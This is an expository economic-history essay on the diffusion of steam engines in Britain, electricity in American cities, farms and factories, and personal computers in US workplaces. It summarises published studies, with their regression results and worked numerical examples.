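Suppose a Newcomen engine burns 1,000 tons of coal a year, and a Watt engine of the same power burns 400 tons but costs £300 a year more in other ways. The Watt engine is the better buy only if coal costs more than 10 shillings (half a pound) a ton. At 5 shillings it saves £150 of coal a year, and at 20 shillings it saves £600.

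According to *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70* (Bottomley, 2024), the early Newcomen engine could be profitable only at coal mines, where fuel cost almost nothing, and at mines such as those in Cornwall, where the tin and copper were valuable enough to cover the cost of the coal.

### Counting engines by county

John Kanefsky and John Robey published a list of Britain's eighteenth-century steam engines in 1980. It gives each engine's year of construction, design, county and industry. *The early diffusion of the steam engine in Britain, 1700–1800* (Nuvolari, Verspagen and von Tunzelmann, 2011) is the main study of the engines' geography and uses an updated version of the list with 2,279 engines.

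The list does not show how long an engine ran or when its owner scrapped it, so a county with 50 engines on the list may have had far fewer at work in 1800. Some engines may appear twice because their owners moved them, and some small ones left no record. Kanefsky's current online version includes only the first erection of each engine, which reduces double counting but still does not show how many engines were in use.

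Nuvolari and colleagues divided the century into three periods. In the first, which lasted until 1733, a patent covered the engine, and the patent's owners charged royalties of up to £350 a year. Builders put up about four engines a year, first on the Midlands coalfields and then in Cornwall and the North East. The very first engine was probably at a Cornish tin mine in 1710, but coal was expensive in Cornwall, and other mines there did not follow until the 1720s. This suggests that seeing a working engine was not enough to make mines adopt one.

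From 1734 to 1774 the pace of engine building rose to about 11 a year. Ironworks in Shropshire began using engines to supplement their water wheels in dry weather, and engines spread to the Clyde Valley in Scotland. From 1775 to 1800 builders put up 479 of the more efficient Watt engines, but they also put up 616 of the older Newcomen engines, more than in the previous 75 years combined.

To compare speeds, Nuvolari and colleagues fitted S-curves to every county with at least ten engines of a given type. They used either the logistic curve that Griliches had used for corn or a more flexible version:

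$$N_t = \frac{K}{\left(1+T\,e^{-a(t-b)}\right)^{1/T}}$$

N is the number of engines built by year t, K is the eventual total, a sets the speed and b sets the timing. When T is 1, this is the ordinary logistic curve. When T is above 1, growth peaks after the county has passed half its eventual total. The table gives the estimated number of years from 10 to 90 percent of that total.

| | Newcomen engines | Watt engines |
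|---|---|---|
| Fastest counties | Lanark 36, Lancashire 38, Glamorgan 38 | Durham 5, Nottingham 7, Lancashire 11 |
| Slowest counties | Warwick 130, Shropshire 114, Cumberland 113 | Warwick 38, London 24, Stafford 24 |
| Average | 68 | 18 |

Counties that adopted early did not always adopt quickly. Warwickshire had an engine by 1714 and was the slowest of all, while Lanark got its first in 1760 and was the fastest for Newcomen engines. Some estimates are very uncertain because the curve had not levelled off by 1800, so the eventual total is a projection. Cumberland, for example, had built 23 Newcomen engines by 1800, but its fitted curve levels off at 564 and reaches half that number in 1878, with a standard error of 325 years.

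The averages probably exaggerate Watt's advantage too. His engines had been on sale for only 26 years when the data end, so any county whose curve had levelled off by then was bound to look fast. Watt could also sell to industries where steam power had been familiar for decades.

### Why Newcomen engines clustered and Watt engines did not

Nuvolari and colleagues calculated Moran's I for the number of engines per county. It is positive when neighbouring counties have similar numbers of engines. The last column uses the less favourable of their two significance tests.

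| Engine and period | Engines built | Moran's I | Significant at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomen, 1700–1733 | 97 | 0.167 | 5% |
| Newcomen, 1734–1774 | 442 | 0.124 | 10% |
| Newcomen, 1775–1800 | 616 | 0.192 | 1% |
| Watt, 1775–1800 | 479 | 0.074 | Not significant |

Newcomen engines were clustered in all three periods, though the evidence for the middle period is weaker. Watt engines were not significantly clustered, but they were unevenly spread. London, Lancashire and Cornwall, which are far apart, had 207 of them, or 43 percent. By contrast, the four counties with the most Newcomen engines form two pairs of neighbours: Northumberland with Durham, and the West Riding of Yorkshire with Lancashire.

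The figures are counts of engines, not engines per person or per factory, so they partly reflect the size of each county's economy. Nuvolari and colleagues did not test whether the difference between 0.192 and 0.074 could be due to chance.

One proposed explanation for the contrast concerns demand. Watt's engine burned less coal, so buyers had less need to be near a coalfield. A few Watt engines went to the South East of England, which had hardly any Newcomen engines.

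Local millwrights usually built Newcomen engines after the patent expired, whereas Watt and his business partner, Matthew Boulton, set out to sell to the whole country. In 1769 Boulton turned down an offer to make Watt's engine under licence in three counties. He told Watt it would not be "worth my while to make for three counties only", but that supplying the world would be worthwhile. The firm later gave distant customers booklets on how to put up and run an engine. It also made horsepower a standard unit, so mill owners could work out what size of engine to buy. The rule in cotton spinning, for example, was one horsepower for every 100 spindles.

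Both explanations predict the same map, so Moran's I cannot separate them.

### What coal prices explain

Nuvolari and colleagues provide more direct evidence on coal with regressions for 1775 to 1800, which relate the number of engines built in each county to its coal price, water wheels, industries and other features. They used negative binomial regression, which suits counts that vary widely and include many zeros. A coefficient of β means that one more unit of a feature multiplies the expected number of engines by e<sup>β</sup>. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5 percent level.

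| Feature of the county | Newcomen engines | Watt engines |
|---|---|---|
| Coal price, in shillings per ton (41 counties) | −0.119* | −0.009 |
| High coal price, yes or no (84 counties) | −1.968* | −1.332* |
| Coal output, in thousands of tons (84) | 0.0009* | 0.0007* |
| Water wheels (84) | 0.004* | −0.002 |
| Blast furnaces (84) | 0.006 | 0.048* |
| Cotton mills (84) | 0.002 | −0.004 |
| Steam patents by residents (84) | 0.183* | −0.021 |
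| Population, in thousands (84) | 0.001 | 0.006* |

Each extra shilling on the price of coal cut the expected number of Newcomen engines by 11 percent, or about 0.7 of an engine, but had no clear effect on Watt engines. This is expected, because Watt engines used less fuel. The contrast is weaker when coal prices are measured only as expensive or not, which covers more counties. By that measure, expensive coal meant 86 percent fewer Newcomen engines and 74 percent fewer Watt engines, and the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. Adoption of Watt's engine therefore probably depended less on cheap coal than adoption of Newcomen's did, but it still depended on it.

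Coal was cheap near the mines, and mines needed pumps, so a low coal price might only indicate that there were mines to drain. Including coal output in the regression partly addresses this problem. The positive result for water wheels fits the practice of using Newcomen engines to supply them with water. It also shows that steam was more than a substitute for water power where water power was scarce.

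Industry mattered for some uses of steam. Each additional blast furnace was associated with about 0.35 more Watt engines. But the mix of industries does not fully explain adoption, because woollen mills took up steam quickly in the West Riding and slowly in Gloucestershire and Wiltshire. Even after allowing for all the listed features, engines were more concentrated in particular counties than expected by chance. Nuvolari and colleagues suggest that counties differed in their ability to absorb the technology.

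### Engine builders and ironworks

Part of that ability was the skill to build and repair an engine. In the first patent period, only a small group of people had this skill, and they took it with them when they moved. Joseph Hornblower built engines in the Midlands, then settled in Cornwall and built them there. Marten Triewald, a Swede, built several in the North East before building a less successful one in Sweden. Henry Beighton wrote a table of proportions for the engine's parts, which made some of this knowledge easier to pass on. He worked for the partnership of Stonier Parrot and George Sparrow, which built more than 15 engines. Staffordshire and Warwickshire had far more early engines than their share of British coal output would suggest, and the historian Michael Flinn attributed this to the partnership's base there. Lawrence Brown later described this kind of supplier effect for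 consumer goods.

After 1733, local craftsmen could build most of an engine, but they still had to order the cylinder. Until the early 1780s, only four ironworks in Britain could cast one: Coalbrookdale and New Willey in Shropshire, Bersham in Denbighshire, and Carron in Stirlingshire. They shipped cylinders to the site, so a county could do without its own foundry as long as someone there could assemble the parts. Nuvolari and colleagues think that the opening of Carron around 1760 set off the rapid adoption in Scotland. But Shropshire had two of the four ironworks and was still one of the slowest counties to adopt, so being near a foundry was not enough to make adoption fast.

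Each additional steam patent was associated with about 0.4 more Newcomen engines, which also suggests that local skill mattered. But the engines could have led to the patents, because people who worked with engines every day were well placed to improve them. The broader supply of craftsmen predated the steam engine. *The Wheels of Change* (2024) stresses the importance of wrights, highly skilled makers of machinery, in the early eighteenth century and traces their training back to the medieval economy.

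### Roads and waterways

A county average can hide large differences between towns in the cost of getting coal. *Transport networks and the adoption of steam engines in England and Wales*, a preliminary draft by Bogart, Bottomley and colleagues (2017), therefore matches 1,688 engines to more than 9,000 parishes. Only 3 percent of parishes got an engine between 1771 and 1800. Within the same county, the odds of getting one were about 12 times as high for parishes with exposed coal as for those without, and about five times as high for coastal parishes as for inland ones.

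Parishes closer to a turnpike (a toll road) or to a navigable river or canal were also more likely to get an engine. Among parishes that had at least one, those nearer a waterway had more engines, but distance from a turnpike made no difference. The advantage of waterways makes sense because coal is heavy, and one horse could pull as much on a canal barge as dozens could in wagons. Population density had no significant effect.

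The analysis uses the transport network as it stood in the early 1770s, so engines built later could not have caused it. But promoters chose the routes of the first canals partly to link coal mines with growing towns, and some of those places might have adopted steam even without canals.

### Did steam raise or lower local skills?

Counties with skilled craftsmen adopted steam more easily, but steam could also change the skills of a county's workers. One view is that factories replaced craftsmen with unskilled machine minders. *Human Capital Formation During the First Industrial Revolution* (De Pleijt, Nuvolari and Weisdorf, 2019) tested this view using the occupations of 2.6 million men in English baptism registers from 1813 to 1820. It classed labourers as unskilled, weavers as lower-skilled, carpenters as medium-skilled and engineers as highly skilled.

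Comparing counties would not show whether engines changed skills or skills attracted engines. So de Pleijt and colleagues first predicted each county's engines per person from the share of its land with rock about 300 million years old, the age of the rock that contains coal. Then they tested whether the predicted number of engines per person was related to skills. Neither engines nor workers can have affected where this rock lies. The share of land with this rock alone accounts for 46 percent of the variation in engines per person.

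They estimated that going from no engines to the West Riding's level, 0.44 per 1,000 people, lowered the unskilled share of workers, which averaged 42 percent, by 13 percentage points. Counties with more engines also had more engineers, wrights and machine makers. But the same increase cut the number of primary schools per person by 64 percent and widened the literacy gap between men and women by 11 percentage points. Steam had no clear effect on men's literacy.

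VoxEU's *Human capital formation during first industrial revolution*, a summary of the research, attributes the findings to unskilled farm workers moving up into skilled factory work. The data are consistent with that but do not follow individuals, so skilled men may have moved to the steam counties from elsewhere. Coal also supported ironmaking and other trades that used heat, so the estimates may capture the effect of coal-based industry as a whole.

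Schools could still help supply the craftsmen whom industry needed, even if industrial counties later built fewer schools. *Education and Skills During the First Industrial Revolution in England*, by De Pleijt, Koschnick and Wallis, examines 350,000 apprenticeship contracts from 1711 to 1805 and finds that new schools made it easier to enter skilled trades.

### How long the early lead lasted

Suffolk, a county without coal, adopted steam engines late. It had none before 1800 and only 16 in 1837, more than a century after the Midlands coalfields adopted them. Bottomley searched newspapers, directories and manufacturers' records and found 66 stationary engines there in 1850 and 305 in 1870. From 1837 total horsepower doubled every six or seven years. Bottomley links this growth to cheaper coastal shipping, which brought the local price of coal closer to its price at the mine. The growth began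 before fuel-saving high-pressure engines were widely used in industry, so cheaper coal is a more likely explanation than more efficient engines.

Even so, the gap in total steam power remained huge. An official return for 1870 recorded 187,336 horsepower in Yorkshire and 1,792 in Suffolk. The return missed about half of Suffolk's power in the industries it covered, but even if it missed none of Yorkshire's, Yorkshire had about 50 times as much. Yorkshire's much larger population explains part of the gap. Suffolk was also still a farming county, with 48 percent of its men working in agriculture in 1851, against 28 percent nationally. Dorset, which had no coal and no engines in 1800, stayed largely rural as well.

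Some counties that adopted steam early were slow to adopt later improvements. After 1800, Cornish engineers led the development of high-pressure engines (Nuvolari and Verspagen, *Technical choice, innovation, and British steam engineering, 1800–50*, 2009), while Lancashire kept to Watt's low-pressure design. Coal was expensive in Cornwall, so mine owners there had more reason to save fuel.

The economic gains from steam also came late. Nuvolari and colleagues note that steam contributed only modestly to British productivity growth until at least the 1830s. Bottomley argues that such estimates understate its importance because they assume that water or wind could have done the same work at a higher cost. Rivers had a limited number of good sites for water wheels, whereas steam-powered factories could stand side by side. In the Suffolk port of Ipswich in 1870, a fertiliser works with 193 horsepower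 stood next to a farm machinery maker with 500. Steam therefore allowed far more industry to gather in one town, where firms could share suppliers and skilled workers.

Lancashire and the West Riding remained industrial centres well into the twentieth century. Despite their lead in steam, their economies suffered when textiles and coal mining declined, and the north of England now has lower productivity than the south-east.

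## Electricity in American cities and on farms

Steam engines could run wherever coal could be delivered, but electric lamps and motors needed a generator or a line connected to one. By 1930, power companies had run lines to most American city homes but few farms. Most farms lacked electricity mainly because nobody had built lines to them, and this changed after the federal government began lending money for construction.

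Thomas Edison opened the country's first commercial central power station in 1882, on Pearl Street in New York's Financial District. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*, he picked the site because many potential customers and investors were nearby. The station's low-voltage current served an area of one square mile. Engineers later sent power much farther by raising the voltage, but until the 1920s companies still built most plants near cities.

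The share of nonfarm homes with electricity rose from 5 percent in 1900 to 85 percent in 1930 (Lewis and Severnini 2017, *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification*). The share of farms with electricity rose from 3.2 percent in 1925 to 10 percent in 1930 (Kitchens and Fishback 2013, *Flip the Switch*). According to the 1940 census, the first to cover lighting, 78.7 percent of all occupied homes had electric lights. The table compares the 1930 figures with those for 1950 from the U.S. Census Bureau's *United States Summary*.

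| | Nonfarm homes | Farms or farm homes | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 85% | 10% | 75 | 8.5 |
| 1950 | 96.6% | 77.7% | 19 | 1.2 |

The gap narrowed by both measures. Kitchens and Fishback report that more than 90 percent of farms had electricity by 1950. The census figure is lower partly because it counts dwellings, and a farm could have several. By 1963, 99 percent of farms had electricity (MinnPost 2017).

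### The cost of a mile of line

A power company pays for poles and wire by the mile and recovers the money from customers, so each customer's share is larger when fewer customers are on each mile of line. Lewis and Severnini quote a 1925 trade magazine that reported 50 to 200 customers per mile in cities and about three in the country. A mile of rural line cost around $2,000, or $667 per customer. At the same cost per mile, a city customer's share would be $10 to $40. City lines may have cost more to build, but even with 50 customers per mile, a city line would have had to cost about 17 times as much to make the shares equal.

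A company that borrows the money at interest rate r and repays it over 25 years needs this much from each customer every year, before charging for any electricity:

$$\frac{C}{n}\cdot\frac{r}{1-(1+r)^{-25}}$$

| | Cost per mile | Customers per mile | Interest rate | Yearly charge per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | $2,000 | 50 | 6% | $3 |
| Country | $2,000 | 3 | 6% | $52 |
| Country, cheaper loan | $2,000 | 3 | 3% | $38 |
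| Country, cheaper line | $850 | 3 | 6% | $22 |
| Country, both | $850 | 3 | 3% | $16 |

Electric companies had good reason to serve towns first. In a 1920s trial, the electricity industry's own association supervised the building of lines to 359 rural families and lost $8,000 on a $94,000 investment.

Companies also expected farms to use little power. In the Red Wing Project, an experiment in Minnesota from 1923 to 1928, eight farms used 50 percent more power than the organisers had predicted. But the farms used the appliances for free, so they were a poor guide to what paying customers would do. Farmers could buy their own generators, but fewer than 4 percent had done so by 1930, probably because the machines were expensive to buy and run.

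### Loans and cooperatives

President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) in May 1935, and Congress made it permanent a year later. It offered 25-year loans for power lines at about 3 percent interest, when similar loans usually cost 6 percent. It also lent money for wiring houses. Most private companies did not apply because they thought the low electricity prices the agency required would make the lines unprofitable. About 90 percent of the money went to cooperatives, nonprofit companies owned by their customers.

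To get a loan, farmers had to form a cooperative, map the proposed line, get permission to cross people's land and negotiate a wholesale price for power. The agency supplied model legislation and engineers, and trained managers. According to Kitchens and Fishback, a typical project borrowed $230,000 to build 250 miles of line for about 800 customers, three quarters of them farms. That is 3.2 customers per mile, almost exactly the density companies had considered hopeless.

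The agency's engineers doubled the distance between poles and removed bulky hardware, which helped cut the cost of a mile of line from $2,000 to $850. As the table shows, a saving of that size lowers the yearly charge more than a halved interest rate does.

Farmers also needed persuading. Many distrusted cooperatives because dairy and other cooperatives had failed in the 1920s. Power companies sent people to local meetings to raise doubts about what members would owe if the cooperative failed, although a member risked only a $5 fee. REA staff went to the same meetings to explain the benefits and the steps for getting a loan.

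By 1940 the agency had lent to as many as 600 cooperatives in 44 states, according to Technology's Stories. Their lines had connected more than 956,000 farms, more than doubling the number that had electricity in 1935. In Minnesota the share of farms with electricity rose from 30 percent in 1940 to 79.7 percent in 1945.

The low interest rate was worth about 19 percent of the amount borrowed, compared with ordinary farm mortgages at 5 percent. But borrowers repaid reliably, and only 0.7 percent were behind on the principal at the end of 1942. Rural lines could evidently pay for themselves when builders kept costs down and borrowed at low rates. Private companies and other federal projects, such as the Tennessee Valley Authority's dams, also extended rural service, so the REA was not responsible for every new connection.

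### Effects on farm counties

Kitchens and Fishback studied 1,377 counties with fewer than 20,000 people, mostly in the Midwest and South. They tested whether counties that received more REA money per farm did better between about 1930 and 1940. They accounted for each county's starting conditions, other federal spending, and distance from existing power stations and transmission lines.

Counties that received loans got an average of $77 per farm in 1967 prices, which raised the value of output per farm by about 5.4 percent. Farm output in these counties still fell by about 5 percent over the decade because of the Depression, but without the loans it would have fallen by about 10 percent. The estimate is an average over all farms in a county, including those the lines did not reach, so connected farms presumably gained more. Land values also held up better, and infant mortality fell faster.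 The loans had little effect on shops and factories and no clear effect on population.

Counties that received REA loans might have done better even without them, because the REA preferred projects near the existing grid, where wholesale power was cheap. To test for this, Kitchens and Fishback checked whether loans made after 1935 were correlated with growth in the 1920s, which the loans could not have caused. With the full set of controls, they found no significant relationship.

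That check is reassuring but not conclusive. Counties with similar growth in the 1920s could still have fared differently in the Depression. Kitchens and Fishback treat distance from the grid as the main influence on who got loans, yet their two distance measures explain only 3.3 percent of the variation in loans per farm. Other factors explain the rest, and one may have been how well organised local farmers were, which could also have helped their farms.

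Instead of using the loans, Lewis and Severnini measured how far 2,162 rural counties were from the nearest large power plant as more than 600 new plants opened between 1930 and 1960. Connections were cheaper closer to a plant. Companies chose plant sites mainly for fuel, cooling water and access to city markets. They are unlikely to have chosen sites to serve rural customers, who used less than a tenth of a typical plant's output.

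Lewis and Severnini then compared counties within the same state. Where a plant opened nearby, farm employment and land values rose relative to other counties, but total population and local incomes barely changed. The main results held when they left out counties within 30 miles of a plant, left out the Tennessee Valley, or counted only privately owned plants.

Lewis and Severnini also estimated that a typical farm household would have given up 24 percent of its income for electricity, enough to justify a line with fewer than four farms per mile. This estimate is much less certain than the direction of the effects. A plant ten miles closer raised farmland values by only about 0.45 percent, and they had to extrapolate from that to a county where every farm gained electricity. Their calculation implies that full electrification would more than double the value of farmland, an increase that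 seems too large.

### Whether an early connection had lasting effects

By 1960 nearly every farm had electricity, so any direct advantage from getting it earlier should have ended. To see whether it did, Lewis and Severnini looked at the rural counties whose distance to a power plant fell most between 1930 and 1960. They called a county "early" if most of the drop came before 1940 and "late" if most came afterwards.

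The early and late counties had grown at similar rates between 1910 and 1930. By 2000, the early counties had 15 percent more people and 18 percent more jobs than comparable late ones. In 1990, housing and land there were worth 10 to 12 percent more. The extra jobs were mostly in shops, construction and services, with no clear gain in manufacturing.

Near cities, counties that got electricity early lost farmland and gained residents, which suggests that electricity helped determine where suburbs grew. Once a suburb had houses, shops and neighbours, it could keep attracting people even after all other places had power. In remote counties, the gains seem to have come through farming. Farm revenue per worker in early counties was 15 percent higher by 2000, and their larger farm population supported more local businesses.

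This is evidence that a temporary lead can have permanent effects, but it is less direct than the evidence on farming in the 1930s because other differences could build up over seventy years. Similar growth before 1930 does not rule out an advantage that appeared in the 1930s, such as other public works near the new plants. Lewis and Severnini's main results did remain after they accounted for interstate highways.

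### Factories near hydroelectric plants

Electricity provided less than 10 percent of the power in American factories in 1900 and almost 80 percent in 1930. Factories near hydroelectric plants could buy cheap electricity before long-distance lines were common. But simply comparing them with other factories would be misleading, because a river also helps with transport and can drive machinery directly.

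Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, dealt with this by comparing industries within counties. Cheap electricity should help an industry that uses a lot of power, such as flour milling, more than one that uses little. Suppose output per worker grew as follows:

| | County near hydropower | County far from hydropower |
|---|---|---|
| Industry using much power | 45% | 30% |
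| Industry using little power | 24% | 20% |
| Difference | 21 points | 10 points |

The estimated effect is 21 minus 10, or 11 percentage points. The estimate would not change if a better railway raised both figures in the near county's column, or if an invention in flour milling raised both figures in the top row.

Fiszbein and colleagues studied how being near a hydroelectric plant affected output per worker in 142 industries across 134 mostly urban areas. They measured each industry's need for power in 1890, before factories used much electricity, and counted a county as near a plant if it was within 70 kilometres of one. By 1900, being near a plant had raised output per worker in industries with high power needs by 4 percent relative to those with low needs. The effect grew to about 11 percent by 1920 and stayed there until 1940.

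The method would fail if these counties had some other advantage that particularly helped industries that used a lot of power. Fiszbein and colleagues found no sign of one in 1880. Allowing for the size and growth of local manufacturing changed their results little.

The evidence for 1920 is stronger than for 1900. The main map of hydroelectric plants dates from 1912, so some of them may not have existed in 1900. When Fiszbein and colleagues used a shorter list of plants from 1900, the estimates were much noisier, though they still showed a gain by 1920.

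### Access to power and the redesign of factories

The economist Paul David gave the best-known explanation for why electricity was slow to raise productivity in his 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Factories began using electricity in the 1880s, but the large national productivity gains came in the 1920s. David argued that factory owners needed decades to learn how to use electricity well and to replace their old buildings and equipment.

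In a steam-powered factory, the engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the motion to each machine, so machines had to stand where the belts could reach them. An owner could replace the engine with a large electric motor and keep the shafts and belts. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, because the owner could then arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the others.

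Fiszbein and colleagues argue that the delay came more from a lack of cheap power than from the need to redesign factories. When they compared industries across the whole country, as earlier researchers had, gains appeared only in 1930. They found earlier gains only when they also compared places with and without hydropower. Near hydropower plants, factories also changed their equipment and mix of occupations within about ten years.

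Records of individual factories show that both access and redesign mattered. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron 2025) followed 714 cotton mills in North Carolina, where the share using electricity rose from 5 percent in 1905 to 83 percent in 1926. Mills that adopted electricity raised output per worker by about 10 percent relative to mills that did not. This comparison accounts for permanent differences between mills, but not for other changes that coincided with electrification, such as the arrival of a new manager.

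In North Carolina's other industries, factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity than those more than 70 kilometres away. Factories in between were no more likely to use it than the most distant ones, which supports the argument that access to power affected adoption. Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11 percent more per worker than mills without it, while mills that combined it with steam or water power produced only about 1 percent more, a difference that could be due to chance. This fits David's argument that old equipment limited the gains from electricity, although the fully electric mills may have differed in other ways.

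The two accounts can both be true if new factories produced much of the early gain. Fiszbein and colleagues measured whole industries in each county, combining new and old factories, so an industry could improve quickly while the owners of its older factories were slow to rebuild.

After 1915, the great majority of new mills in North Carolina used electricity. Of the 136 that opened after 1919, only 19 did not use it, and five of those were in towns where no other mill had it. Owners of older mills had already paid for steam engines and water wheels, so they had less reason to switch.

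A region that industrialised late could therefore overtake an older one. In 1929, cotton mills in North Carolina bought 77 percent of their power as electricity, compared with 41 percent in Massachusetts, a much older textile centre. These figures leave out electricity that mills generated themselves, so the gap in total electricity use may have been different.

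## Personal computers in American workplaces

By the 1990s almost every American workplace had electricity and could buy personal computers (PCs), so infrastructure, which had held back farms, was no longer much of an obstacle. Offices in some cities still bought far more PCs than similar offices elsewhere, which makes the PC a good test of whether local human capital affects adoption.

### Computers per worker in 160 metropolitan areas

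In *Information Technology Diffusion, Human Capital, and Spillovers*, Doms and Lewis (2005) measured these differences with a survey of business sites by Harte-Hanks, a private company. The survey provided about 80,000 usable responses in each even-numbered year from 1990 to 2002, and most of the analysis covers 160 metropolitan areas. Over that period, the average rose from 16.7 to 52.3 PCs per 100 employees. The survey excludes computers bought for home use, and its measure combines whether sites adopted PCs with how extensively they used them.

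To account for differences in cities' industries, Doms and Lewis compared sites in the same narrowly defined industry and size class, and calculated how far each city's sites were above or below the others. This assumes that a bank in New York does the same work as a bank of similar size in Houma, Louisiana, which may be wrong if one of them is a head office.

*The Diffusion of Personal Computers across the U.S.* (Doms 2005) reports that the San Francisco Bay Area had the most computers per worker in 1990. Even after the adjustment, its average site had 15.9 more PCs per 100 employees than the average one in Hickory, North Carolina, a centre of furniture making. By 2002 the gap had grown to 28.8. Of the 159 areas other than the Bay Area, 65 moved closer to it and 94 fell further behind.

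The gap between the Bay Area and Hickory narrowed relative to average use, though. It was almost as large as the average in 1990 and slightly more than half the average in 2002.

Doms and Lewis (2006), in *Labor Supply and Personal Computer Adoption*, also tested whether older equipment or company policy could explain the differences between cities. Accounting for the mainframes and other systems already at each site changed most cities' figures by less than one PC per 100 employees. Accounting for how many PCs the same company had at its sites in other cities changed most figures by less than two.

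### Did educated workers cause the lead?

Doms and Lewis compared PC use with each city's college share, defined as the share of workers with a four-year degree plus half the share with one to three years of college. Across 230 metropolitan areas, college share accounted for about half the variation in PC use. A city with a college share 10 percentage points higher, roughly the difference between San Francisco and Dallas, had 4.5 more PCs per 100 workers in 1990 and 6.9 more in 2000.

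This correlation doesn't show that education led to adoption, because companies that use many computers may attract graduates, or tax breaks for technology companies may bring both graduates and computers to a city. Doms and Lewis therefore looked for older differences between cities that affected the supply of graduates but had no obvious connection with computers. Economists call such a variable an instrument. De Pleijt and colleagues used one when they predicted the number of steam engines from the location of coal-bearing rock.

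Doms and Lewis used two instruments to predict each area's college share, then tested whether the predicted share was related to PC use. The first was whether the area had a land-grant college. Congress gave states land in 1862 to fund agricultural colleges, many of which became large universities. The 35 areas with one had college shares about 6.5 points higher in 2000 than areas without one. The second instrument was the number of college places per working-age resident in 1971, ten years before IBM introduced its PC. In 2000, a predicted share 10 points higher went with 6.0 more PCs per 100 workers, slightly less than the 6.9 for the actual share.

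Doms and Lewis used immigration to study changes during the 1990s. New immigrants tend to settle near earlier arrivals from the same country, and their education varied greatly by country. The college share was about 8 percent among Mexican workers who arrived in the 1990s and about 80 percent among Indian workers. If a city had 10 percent of the country's Mexican immigrants in 1980, Doms and Lewis assigned it 10 percent of the new Mexican arrivals. They added up the assigned arrivals from all parts of the world to predict the change in each city's college share. A predicted rise of 10 percentage points was associated with 12 more PCs per 100 workers. That is about twice the estimate from actual changes in college share, but it is imprecise, and the difference could be due to chance.

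Both kinds of instrument have weaknesses. Immigrants who speak little English may take jobs that involve fewer computers, whatever their schooling. Universities may spread computers directly, for example when their researchers start companies. Doms and Lewis partly tested the second possibility. Areas with a ranked doctoral programme in computer science had about two more PCs per 100 workers, but accounting for this reduced the estimated effect of a 10-point difference in college share only from 6.9 to 6.1 PCs. The estimate was also 6.1 when they accounted for computer science departments, the mix of occupations and the size of the local computer industry together.

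Graduates over 30 accounted for most of the effect, so young people bringing computer skills from college to work were probably not the only cause.

The local computer industry still mattered. Doms attributed about two thirds of the Bay Area's lead over Hickory to education and about one third to companies that made software, computers and communications equipment. In cities with many software workers, other industries used more PCs. Software workers often moved to jobs in other industries, and Doms and Lewis suggest that they took their knowledge with them. Workers who made computer hardware moved less often, and a large hardware industry had no clear effect on PC use in other industries. This pattern fits a contact model in which knowledge spreads when people change jobs, though the samples of job changers were very small.

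### A choice between two techniques

Beaudry, Doms and Lewis (2010), in *Should the PC be Considered a Technological Revolution*, developed a model of why skilled cities adopted first and what adoption did to their wages. Firms in every city make the same product and can choose between two techniques. The old one uses ordinary capital, K, and the new one uses computers, C. Both also need skilled workers, S, and unskilled workers, U:

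$$Y_{\text{old}}=K^{1-\alpha}\left[aS^{\sigma}+(1-a)U^{\sigma}\right]^{\alpha/\sigma}$$

$$Y_{\text{new}}=C^{1-\alpha}\left[bS^{\sigma}+(1-b)U^{\sigma}\right]^{\alpha/\sigma}$$

The weights a and b set how much skilled workers contribute, and b is larger than a because the new technique relies more on skill. The number σ, between 0 and 1, sets how easily firms can replace one kind of worker with the other, and α is labour's share of costs. Capital costs the same everywhere, but wages are set locally because workers cannot move in the basic model.

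Before computers arrive, firms hire each kind of worker until one more would add only as much output as that worker costs. The pay of skilled workers relative to unskilled workers, called the return to skill, is therefore

$$\omega=\frac{w_S}{w_U}=\frac{a}{1-a}\left(\frac{S}{U}\right)^{\sigma-1}$$

Because σ − 1 is negative, skill is cheap where it is plentiful.

Once computers are available, firms compare the cost of the two techniques. With the best mix of workers, a unit of labour for the old technique costs

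$$c(a)=\left[a^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}w_S^{-\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}+(1-a)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}w_U^{-\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}\right]^{-\frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma}}$$

For the new technique it costs c(b), the same formula with b in place of a. If r<sub>K</sub> and r<sub>C</sub> are the rental prices of ordinary capital and computers, the new technique is cheaper when

$$\frac{c(b)}{c(a)}<\left(\frac{r_K}{r_C}\right)^{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}$$

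The right-hand side is the same in every city. The left-hand side rises with the return to skill, because higher pay for skilled workers adds more to the cost of the technique that relies on them. There is therefore one break-even return, ω\*, and firms adopt computers only where the return to skill is below it. As a result, cities with plentiful, cheap skilled labor switch first.

Adoption then raises the return to skill. Firms that switch want more skilled workers, but the city has a fixed number, so they bid up skilled workers' pay. As the return approaches ω\*, the new technique loses its cost advantage. In some cities the return reaches ω\* while part of the workforce still uses the old technique, so both techniques stay in use. In cities with even more skill, every firm switches before the return gets that high.

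Let φ<sub>L</sub> be the ratio of skilled to unskilled workers at which the old technique alone would produce a return of ω\*, and φ<sub>H</sub> the ratio at which the new technique alone would produce it. The change in the return is then

$$\Delta\ln\omega=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } S/U\le\phi_L\\[4pt](1-\sigma)\ln\dfrac{S/U}{\phi_L} & \text{if } \phi_L<S/U\le\phi_H\\[8pt](1-\sigma)\ln\dfrac{\phi_H}{\phi_L} & \text{if } S/U>\phi_H\end{cases}$$

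Cities between the two limits all end up with the same return. The return rises more in cities with more skilled workers because it started lower there.

### An example with two cities

Suppose a is 0.5, b is 0.6, σ is 0.5 and α is two thirds, and computers rent for about a seventh less than ordinary capital. The break-even return is then 1.8, meaning skilled workers earn 1.8 times as much as unskilled ones.

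| | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled workers | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Unskilled workers | 9,000 | 8,000 |
| Return to skill before computers | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Cost of new technique compared with old, at those wages | 2.4% lower | 1.4% higher |
| Share of workers using new technique afterwards | 41% | 0% |
| Return to skill afterwards | 1.8 | 2.0 |

In City A, skilled pay rises by 12 percent and unskilled pay falls by about 7 percent. Nothing changes in City B. The return to skill has risen only in City A, which adopted computers, but it is still lower there than in City B, which did not.

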